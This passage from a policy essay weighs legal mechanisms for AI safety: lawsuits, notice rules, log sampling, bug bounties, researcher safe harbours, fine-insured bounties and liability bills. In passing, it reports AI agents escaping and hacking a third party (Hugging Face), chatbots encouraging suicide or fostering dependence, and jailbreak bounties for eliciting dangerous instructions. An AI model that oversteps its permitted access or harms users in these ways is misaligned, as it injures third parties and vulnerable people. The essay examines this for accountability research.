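Failing to look for a danger can be negligent, because a reasonably careful company tests a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Ramakrishnan, who makes the argument about discouraged testing, also thinks a developer would hurt its case by telling a jury that nobody could have predicted its model's behaviour. The jury might ask why the developer released something so unpredictable, and award punitive damages.

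Ramakrishnan found no developer that had tried that defence when sued over an injury from its model's dangerous behaviour. Each defendant said instead that it had taken reasonable precautions. In its reply to the Raines, OpenAI cites its published safety scores and "thorough testing" of GPT-4o before release, including tests related to users' mental health. A company can say this only if it ran the tests and kept the results.

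The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of testing too little. Several complaints allege that it squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week so that it could release GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. If a jury believes this, other developers will have reason to test more and to let their safety staff finish. Ramakrishnan notes that, under a negligence rule, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that following the best testing practices offers some protection against a ruinous judgment.

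Private lawsuits can also reveal dangers that a company has failed to look for. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that plaintiffs' investigations helped bring about car recalls. Engineers can inspect a car without the manufacturer's help, but they have more trouble independently inspecting an AI model that exists only on the developer's servers.

There is reason to expect liability to increase testing for familiar harms, such as an AI system encouraging suicide, because courts and juries now know about them and a developer that did not test for them would look careless. The argument is weaker for a danger that only the developer suspects, because a plaintiff would have to persuade a jury that a careful company would have looked for it.

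### Candid warnings as evidence

Plaintiffs can also use developers' public statements about risk against them. In November 2026 four non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, seeking a court order rather than money. Much of the introduction to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of statements by the companies and their leaders. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on how advanced AI could destroy humanity. It also cites a warning in Anthropic's share-sale documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

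A developer that had never discussed these risks would have given the plaintiffs less to quote. But Anthropic could not safely have left out the insurance warning, because investors can sue under securities law if a company conceals a serious risk when selling them shares. Plaintiffs in injury and consumer cases can then use that disclosure against the company. Executives have no legal duty to volunteer estimates in interviews, so those who do may be the first to stop on a lawyer's advice.

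### An antitrust suit over slowing down

In another lawsuit, the alleged violation is an agreement to be cautious. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow their progress together so that safety measures could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly expressed agreement that day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of all such subscribers.

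The subscribers argue that the companies made an illegal agreement among competitors, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the subscribers also cite a statement that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The subscribers do not object to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private deals between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

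The suit may fail early. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, the 2007 antitrust decision that made complaints harder to sustain, the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself suggest an agreement. Four executives who publicly endorse the same idea could have an agreement or could simply share an opinion. The subscribers would also have to show that the companies actually slowed down and that this harmed them.

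Even a weak claim could be expensive, because antitrust law triples the damages. If ten million subscribers each paid $240 a year and a slowdown made the service worth 5% less, they would lose $120 million a year, and the companies would owe $360 million for each year. Nobody could bring an equally valuable claim against companies for moving too fast, because people exposed to a greater risk of catastrophe have not yet suffered a harm that can be measured in money. The closest is the non-profits' suit, which seeks no damages.

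The companies' worries about cooperating probably predate the antitrust suit. Before anyone sued, Amodei had asked the government in an essay for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", so Anthropic already saw the legal danger. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. If companies now avoid discussing a joint slowdown, each can still slow down alone without legal risk, but it would lose ground to the others.

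## Rules that would change who sues and what they must prove

Congress chose to triple antitrust damages, which helps explain why four subscribers would sue over a slowdown that may never have happened. Legislatures could also change who may sue over AI, how much plaintiffs can win and what evidence they must produce. Most of these changes would improve private lawsuits in one respect and weaken them in another.

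### Real harm, testers and fixed sums

In the 1990s, lawyers in California realised that the state's consumer law let them sue over trivial violations without an injured client. They sued car dealers for writing "APR" instead of "annual percentage rate", and nail salons for using one bottle of polish on several customers. In 2004 voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property. *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper by Goldberg and Hansen for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, calls for similar limits on AI suits.

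Requiring plaintiffs to show harm would prevent suits over a missing notice that misled nobody. But if a tester found that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, nobody could sue until the advice had harmed a patient.

A legislature could instead pay testers. State courts don't have to follow the federal rule on standing, and Congress could give testers a share of a claim that belongs to the government, as the False Claims Act does for private plaintiffs. The payment would have to rise with the seriousness of the fault. If finding a missing label earned the same $5,000 as finding a chatbot that coached users in self-harm, testers would look for missing labels because they are easier to find.

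Fixed damages make it worthwhile to sue over small losses, but the total can far exceed the harm. In Illinois, White Castle employees sued the restaurant chain for scanning their fingerprints without the disclosures that the state's biometric law requires. With every scan counted as a violation, the company faced up to $17 billion in damages to 9,500 employees, or about $1.8 million each. Illinois amended the law in 2024 to limit damages to one payment per person. At $1,000 each, the total for those employees would be $9.5 million.

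Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study for the technology-industry group Chamber of Progress that found members of class actions under the Illinois law received $506 on average, while their lawyers received $11.5 million. These figures compare one person's payment with the fee for a whole case. In a class of 50,000 people, payments of $506 would total $25.3 million, more than twice the lawyers' fee.

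Limiting damages to actual losses would avoid a case like White Castle's, but the chatbot subscribers who each lost $10 would again have no reason to sue. One payment per person, larger for more dangerous faults, seems a better compromise, though courts would have to spend time deciding how dangerous each fault was.

### A warning before the suit

Goldberg and Hansen would rather give companies a chance to fix a violation before anyone punishes them. For a violation like a missing age warning, a notice is much faster than a lawsuit. California's attorney general gave companies this chance under the state's privacy law, and reported in 2021 that 75% of those that received a notice had come into compliance.

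The drawback is that a company can safely wait for a notice before complying. Suppose compliance costs $100,000 and the company has a 10% chance each year of receiving a notice. Waiting would cost an average of $10,000 in the first year, compared with $100,000 for complying now. Lawyers would also stop looking for violations if finding one earned them nothing. A legislature could address this by making the company pay a modest fee to whoever sent a valid notice.

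A warning also gives the company time to change the evidence. Stability AI blocked the prompts Getty had complained about, which was reasonable but made the fault harder to demonstrate. A notice rule for AI should require the company to keep a copy of the disputed version and its logs. The notice requirement should not apply to people who have already suffered serious injury, since a repair would not compensate them.

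In qui tam cases, government screening lets officials investigate before the defendant has to answer. Similar screening here would remove some weak suits without alerting the company, but it would also cause delay and let political preferences influence which cases proceed. PPI would go further and let only officials enforce new AI rules. Goldberg and Hansen argue that officials investigate before they sue, can tell careless companies from unlucky ones, and can negotiate an order that shows the rest of the industry what to do.

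That would work best if officials had enough staff and were interested in the full range of harms. Disability law gives reason to doubt they would be, because the Justice Department brings few cases over inaccessible websites. A compromise would give an agency 90 days to take over a suit, reject it with published reasons, or let it go ahead.

### Counting the failed prompts

American courts often let plaintiffs' lawyers keep their failed prompts private, but a rule could require the lawyers to disclose every test prompt. Getty's 2,600 unsuccessful attempts on Stability's newer models came out at trial in London and helped the judge reach a sounder conclusion.

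Full disclosure would also expose the lawyer's strategy and discourage testing before a suit. A narrower rule would require a sworn statement of how many attempts the legal team made, how many succeeded, and which version of the model was tested. The count would have to include early exploration. Otherwise a lawyer could try 200,000 prompts to find one that worked, run it 40 more times, and report only the 40.

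A judge could approve a protocol for sampling the developer's logs, before either side looked at the data, to estimate how often ordinary users receive the harmful output. Even a complete count of test prompts doesn't show this. The two sides would agree on what counts as harmful, and an independent expert would draw conversations from the logs at random. Reviewers who did not know which side a result favoured would then classify the conversations.

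Suppose the developer has stored one billion conversations, and its software has flagged 1% of them as risky. The expert samples 10,000 flagged conversations and 10,000 others, and reviewers find 100 harmful ones in the flagged sample and none in the other. This suggests that about 100,000 of all the flagged conversations are harmful. But finding none in the other sample is consistent with a harmful rate of up to about three in 10,000 among all unflagged conversations, which would mean the software missed almost 300,000 harmful ones.

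Sampling this way gives a much better estimate for the flagged group than drawing all 20,000 at random, which would turn up only about two of the 100,000 flagged harmful conversations. The court can also see how much uncertainty remains. However, the parties must pay for experts, and strangers get to read private conversations. A protocol also can't recover logs that the developer never kept, or use records of an open-weight model running on users' own computers.

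### Making losers pay

In *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blames frivolous suits against new technologies on the lack of a "loser-pays" rule in American courts.

Cheap AI drafting would strengthen the case for making losing plaintiffs pay the company's legal costs. When suing costs $800, a claim for $30,000 with a 5% chance of success gains an average of $700. If losing plaintiffs had to pay the company's legal costs of $15,000, the same suit would lose an average of $13,550. But the rule would also discourage a sound but modest claim. A claim for $5,000 with a 60% chance of success would go from an average gain of $2,200 to an average loss of $3,800.

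A rule that made plaintiffs pay the defendant's fees only in baseless suits would spare the second plaintiff. Federal courts already let winning defendants recover fees in civil rights and disability cases if the suit was frivolous, but this has not stopped serial disability suits. Many of them have some merit, and most settle before a judge can decide. Some plaintiffs also have too little money to pay the company's fees. A better rule might make law firms that file many baseless cases pay the fees, and let defendants ask for an early ruling at low cost.

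### Protecting a company's own tests

A legislature could bar plaintiffs from using the results of internal safety tests, so that developers don't avoid learning about their models' dangers. American law already does something similar for hospitals, which can share confidential reports of medical errors with registered safety organisations. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can also avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator.

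Complete secrecy would go too far for AI. It would have kept Meta's 2019 test of Instagram's recommendations out of New Mexico's case.

A more limited rule could protect a developer from punitive damages only if it promptly reported a bad result to a regulator and either warned users or fixed the fault before release. In the earlier example, an internal report about an unfixable fault raised a developer's expected damages from $3 million to $18 million. Under the limited rule, a developer that reported the fault to a regulator and warned users would still face $3 million in expected damages, but testing would no longer add $15 million.

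Another approach is to require the tests. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, recommends that Congress create a duty to test for unexpected capabilities, including the ability to act as an agent. Ramakrishnan calls governing frontier AI through liability alone "in certain respects perverse" and wants the government or neutral experts empowered to check that developers are investigating the risks properly.

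### How a bug bounty handles reports

Someone who finds a fault can report it through a bug bounty without suing or showing that anyone was harmed. The finder sends the company a description of the fault and the steps to reproduce it. Staff, often from a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, then run those steps, so the finder usually earns nothing for a fault that appears only once.

Bounty programs usually pay only the first person to report a fault, and they count two reports as the same fault if one repair would fix both. If 50 people find the same fault, a $25,000 bounty costs the company $25,000 in total, while a statute that gave each person $5,000 would cost it $250,000 plus lawyers' fees.

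Deciding what counts as a duplicate is harder with AI models than with ordinary software. Two people may use very different prompts to get the same instructions for making a poison, and nobody can point to the line of code responsible. Some AI bounties avoid this problem by asking for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions.

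Staff then rate the fault's severity. CVSS, a standard system for software, gives a score from 0 to 10 based on factors such as how difficult the attack is and how much data it exposes. It was not designed for harmful conversations, so a sensible rating for AI would also consider how serious the harm could be, how reliably the method works and how many users might encounter the fault by accident.

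AI companies have offered widely varying payments:

- In March 2025 OpenAI raised the top reward in its security programme from $20,000 to $100,000. That August it separately offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.
- In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. In a public challenge earlier that year, it paid $55,000 in total to four winners.
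- In October 2025 Google launched an AI programme with rewards of up to $30,000, mainly for attacks that make its products take harmful actions or leak data. It excluded jailbreaks and harmful content, and asked people to report those through the product instead.

Bounty programs solve some of the worst problems of private lawsuits, because they pay more for worse faults, reject duplicate reports and give the company time to make repairs. But the company chooses which faults to pay for and judges the reports. It can also keep the results confidential and leave the fault unrepaired. A bounty for jailbreaks would not address a chatbot that gradually makes a lonely teenager dependent on it.

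In a defence bill for fiscal 2024, Congress told the Defense Department to create a bounty programme for the AI models it was adopting, but only for security flaws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) proposed extending it to "unsafe model behaviors". A government bounty could reward people for finding faults that a company would prefer to leave out of its own programme.

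### Safe harbours for researchers

Many researchers would look for faults unpaid if they did not risk punishment. Klyman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that leading companies' terms of use prohibited independent safety research, so a researcher who bypassed a model's safeguards could lose their account or face legal action. That action could be based on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, or a section of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks.

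*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, proposes two protections for researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on privacy and on reporting flaws. Companies would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) and would protect their accounts from suspension (a technical safe harbour). Because a company cannot easily tell a researcher from an attacker, it could let universities or other independent bodies vouch for people, or offer a fair appeal after a suspension. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in support.

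Most of this depended on companies volunteering. Several told Klyman and colleagues that they would change nothing until the government made them. The three researchers wanted Congress to add generative AI to a bill that would protect research on social media. They also supported an exemption from the copyright rule on digital locks, but the Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024 because it thought the obstacles came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms.

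Publishing a reliable way to get bioweapon instructions from a model could help an attacker who would not have found it alone. Klyman and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. A rule that gives the developer time to make repairs reduces the danger, but no repair can reach every copy of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

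Safe harbours may improve the quality of evidence more than they increase the number of faults found. A university researcher can publish the prompts that failed along with those that worked, and has less reason to prefer faults that earn money. But many unpaid researchers will still prefer looking for a striking jailbreak to spending months reading dull conversations.

### Fine-insured bounties

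The economist Robin Hanson proposed a system of fine-insured bounties to pay people to search for offences. An offender pays a large fine, the first person to prove the offence receives a reward from it, and insurers cover the fine for people who could not otherwise pay.

*The Hook*, part of the Extinction Bounties website, gives the example of a $1,000 fine for littering, all of which goes to whoever reports it. The website applies the same idea to AI. People would buy cameras to catch litterers. An insurer that covered the fine for $10 a year would break even if one customer in 100 littered, so it would try to turn away careless customers. The website predicts that bounty hunters would bring detection close to 100%, though nobody has tested this on a large scale.

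For AI, the offence might be training a model without a required licence or hiding a safety incident. An employee could collect without being injured, so these suits would cover near misses and skipped tests, which ordinary lawsuits leave out. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer before anything went wrong, but it would still need to judge how careful the developer was, which was the difficulty with ordinary liability insurance.

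Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* concedes that bounty hunters and offenders might collude. Suppose a laboratory secretly trains a dangerous model, the fine is $50 million and the hunter's reward is $10 million. The laboratory could offer the hunter $15 million to stay silent, and both would be better off. Polinsky warned about such private deals when the reward is smaller than the fine.

Collusion becomes harder as more people know. If each person wants $11 million to keep quiet, silencing four costs $44 million, which is still less than the fine. Silencing five costs $55 million, so the laboratory would do better to confess. Raising the reward to the full $50 million would remove the gain from buying even one person's silence, but it would also make false accusations more attractive. An accusation with a 1% chance of success would be worth $500,000 on average instead of $100,000.

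Extinction Bounties points out that hunters get paid only after a conviction, which should deter baseless reports. That protection would disappear if a hunter could threaten an accusation and collect a settlement, as Prenda did. The bounties are so large that an employee might even start a forbidden training run and then report it. The system would need a ban on private settlements, independent checks of the evidence, and penalties for planting it.

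Landes and Posner showed that a fine set high to make up for a low chance of detection becomes excessive once private bounty hunters raise that chance. If the rule were also vague, researchers might avoid useful work, including safety tests that involve dangerous behaviour. Fine-insured bounties therefore suit a narrow offence, such as failing to report a large training run, better than a general duty to build safe AI.

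### Bills that would make suing easier

Several American proposals would keep lawsuits central to AI governance and make them easier to win. Even the Trump administration favours liability over new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making developers liable was the best guarantee of safety. But existing law may not cover an AI agent that hacks a computer on its own, because the main hacking statute requires proof of intent. Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anybody being legally responsible.

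Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises. Individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general could sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. They would have to sue within four years of when they discovered the harm or should have discovered it.

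The act would also cancel contract terms that waive users' rights or dictate where and how they can sue. This could let more customers avoid arbitration and reach discovery. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* supports the bill, arguing that it would make safety a standard feature of AI products. The R Street Institute objects that developers would face open-ended standards and respond by avoiding useful risks. The act would apply even to harm that happened before it became law, which the National Law Review notes could raise concerns about fairness and due process. Covering past harm would also do little for deterrence, since developers cannot go back and make an old model safer.

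The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a stricter rule for disasters. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of its model bill for states, defines a catastrophe as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury to at least 500 people;
- at least $1 billion in property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

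If a frontier model caused a catastrophe, its developer would have to pay no matter how careful it had been. Victims could sue alone or as a class, and developers could not force them into arbitration. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model.

The bill would spare victims from reconstructing a developer's training and safety decisions. Harm over 12 months can count together toward its thresholds, so 100 deaths in separate incidents might qualify. But the bill does nothing about near misses, and a developer cannot pay more in damages than it has. It also leaves developers some reason not to look for faults they cannot fix. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) partly addresses this by having courts consider safety testing when deciding whether a model is defective.

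Weil has proposed that courts address uninsurable catastrophes by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a type of fault causes 1,000 accidents of $1 million each for every catastrophe of $1 trillion. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each accident would make the developer pay for the catastrophic risk in advance. However, $1 billion is 1,000 times the harm from each accident, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. Courts would also have trouble estimating how close an accident came to a catastrophe.

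Another way to deal with a developer's limited assets is to make other frontier developers cover the damages it cannot pay, as Friedman proposes in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*. If a $50 billion disaster bankrupted a developer with $10 billion, a rival assigned a quarter of the $40 billion shortfall would owe $10 billion. Rivals would then have a reason to share safety tools and watch one another, and they have more expertise than most law firms. But they might also help each other hide evidence from victims, since every successful claim could cost them money. An agreement among them to slow down could also bring an antitrust suit.

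The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline in November 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a liability clause that covers models' unintended actions against third parties. The clause would suit a case like the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents harmed a company that had never agreed to OpenAI's terms of use. It would not help a user harmed by their own chatbot, and it might not help the victim of someone who misused a model on purpose.

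The draft would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could find faults before anyone had grounds to sue.

Two narrower proposals from October 2026 also concern agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want developers and operators to face civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

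### The case against suits for profit

Goldberg and Hansen object to paying private lawyers for violations that injured nobody, but not to a suit by a family whose child has died. They argue that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products already protect people with real injuries. They also warn that a class settlement over a technical violation could give an injured person a few dollars and extinguish that person's much larger claim.

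Their evidence is strongest for laws that award fixed sums. Illinois courts received nine biometric cases in the year before the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that plaintiffs did not need to show an injury, and 134 in the year after. But the jump in filings doesn't show how many of the cases were baseless, because companies may have been breaking the law all along. Goldberg also helps run the Washington office of Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies.

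R Street objects more broadly to regulation by litigation, which it describes as "selection bias producing fragmentary, delayed signals". That description fits much of the evidence from AI suits so far. R Street prefers industry standards, disclosure that increases with risk, supervised trials of new products and quick ways to settle common disputes. These measures could reveal faults that no lawyer would pursue, if developers took part honestly. R Street still accepts liability for defective systems that cause tangible injuries.

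R Street also says lawyers and administration take 70 to 80 cents of every dollar of tort costs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts the figure at about 50 cents of every dollar awarded, and says a US scheme that compensates people for vaccine injuries without a tort suit delivers about 85% to victims. Even the lower estimate makes lawsuits an expensive way to compensate people. The expense may be worthwhile if suits also uncover dangers and prevent harm, which the vaccine scheme's payments are not meant to do.

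### Trading certification for protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, wants developers to be able to earn protection from some lawsuits. Under his plan, the government would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that joined and passed its audits would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls this kind of offer a carrot and ordinary liability a stick.

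Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone, and Ball thinks an AI developer likewise cannot be responsible for everything people do with intelligence. The comparison's main weakness is that an AI model might help plan the fraud, which a phone company does not normally do. A developer can also often detect and refuse dangerous requests.

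The plan would leave developers liable for their own agents' escapes, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI. The Tumbler Ridge families might lose their claims unless they could prove gross negligence or worse. The Raines' case could depend on whether a court treated a suicidal teenager's conversations as "misuse", which is close to what OpenAI argues. Blocking a suit would also prevent discovery that might have revealed faults to the public, so the auditors would have to be good at finding those faults themselves.

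Developers might all choose the most lenient auditor. To prevent this, Ball would let the government revoke a lax auditor's licence, and every company that auditor had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. That gives careful companies a reason to avoid lax auditors. But if most of the industry used one auditor, the government might hesitate to expose so many companies to lawsuits at once.

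Other bills would protect developers on easier conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would give developers a conditional shield if they disclosed information about training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). An Illinois bill, summarised in the General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published a transparency report and a safety protocol, which is much easier than showing that the protocol works.

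Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon that does $50 billion of damage, even though the developer had been careful. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make the developer pay as much as it could. The Illinois bill would exempt the developer from paying if it had published its protocol, and Ball's basic plan would exempt it if it had been certified. The disagreement is partly about fairness and partly about whether outside auditors or the fear of bankruptcy would do more to make developers act safely.

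The two approaches could be combined. Ball suggests that protection might end above a threshold such as $500 million in property damage. Certification would set the standard of care for ordinary cases of misuse, and developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes.

The table shows how each rule would probably affect the harms that come to light, the evidence about them and what developers do.

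| Rule | Coverage | Evidence | Developer incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring real harm | Leaves out near misses | Ties each case to an actual injury | Less reason to fix a fault before it hurts someone |
| Paying testers | Adds faults without victims, but mainly easy ones if pay is flat | Mostly elicited outputs | More reason to fix faults early |
| Fixed sums | Adds small, widespread harms and trivial violations | No proof of loss | Effort goes to whatever the statute lists |
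| Actual loss only | Leaves out losses too small to sue over | Proof of loss and cause | Payments follow proven harm |
| Notice and time to fix | Fewer searches unless finders get a fee | Company must preserve the disputed version | Fast repairs, but a reason to wait for the letter |
| Government screening | Depends on officials' priorities | Officials can see records early | Fewer payoffs for weak claims, but slower pressure |
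| Disclosing failed prompts | May discourage some testing | Shows how often the tests worked | Less reason to settle over a freak output |
| Court-approved sampling | Can miss very rare faults | Best estimate of what users receive | Rewards a lower failure rate over blocked prompts |
| Fees for baseless suits | Little loss of sound claims if the rule is narrow | Discourages weak cases that reach a ruling | Less reason to pay off weak claims |
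| Protecting internal tests | Companies may find more faults | Plaintiffs may lose some records | More reason to test |
| Bug bounties | Only faults the company chooses to reward | Company staff reproduce the fault | Early repairs, but usually no duty to make them |
| Researcher safe harbours | Adds faults that earn nobody money | Researchers can publish failed tests | Pressure from published findings |
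| Fine-insured bounties | Adds any clearly defined offence | Risk of planted evidence | Strong deterrence, but possible hush money and lost research |
| Strict liability for catastrophes | Only disasters that have happened | No need to prove carelessness | Strong up to the limit of the developer's assets |
| Certification for protection | Whatever auditors look for | Audits partly replace discovery | Depends on how strict the auditors are |
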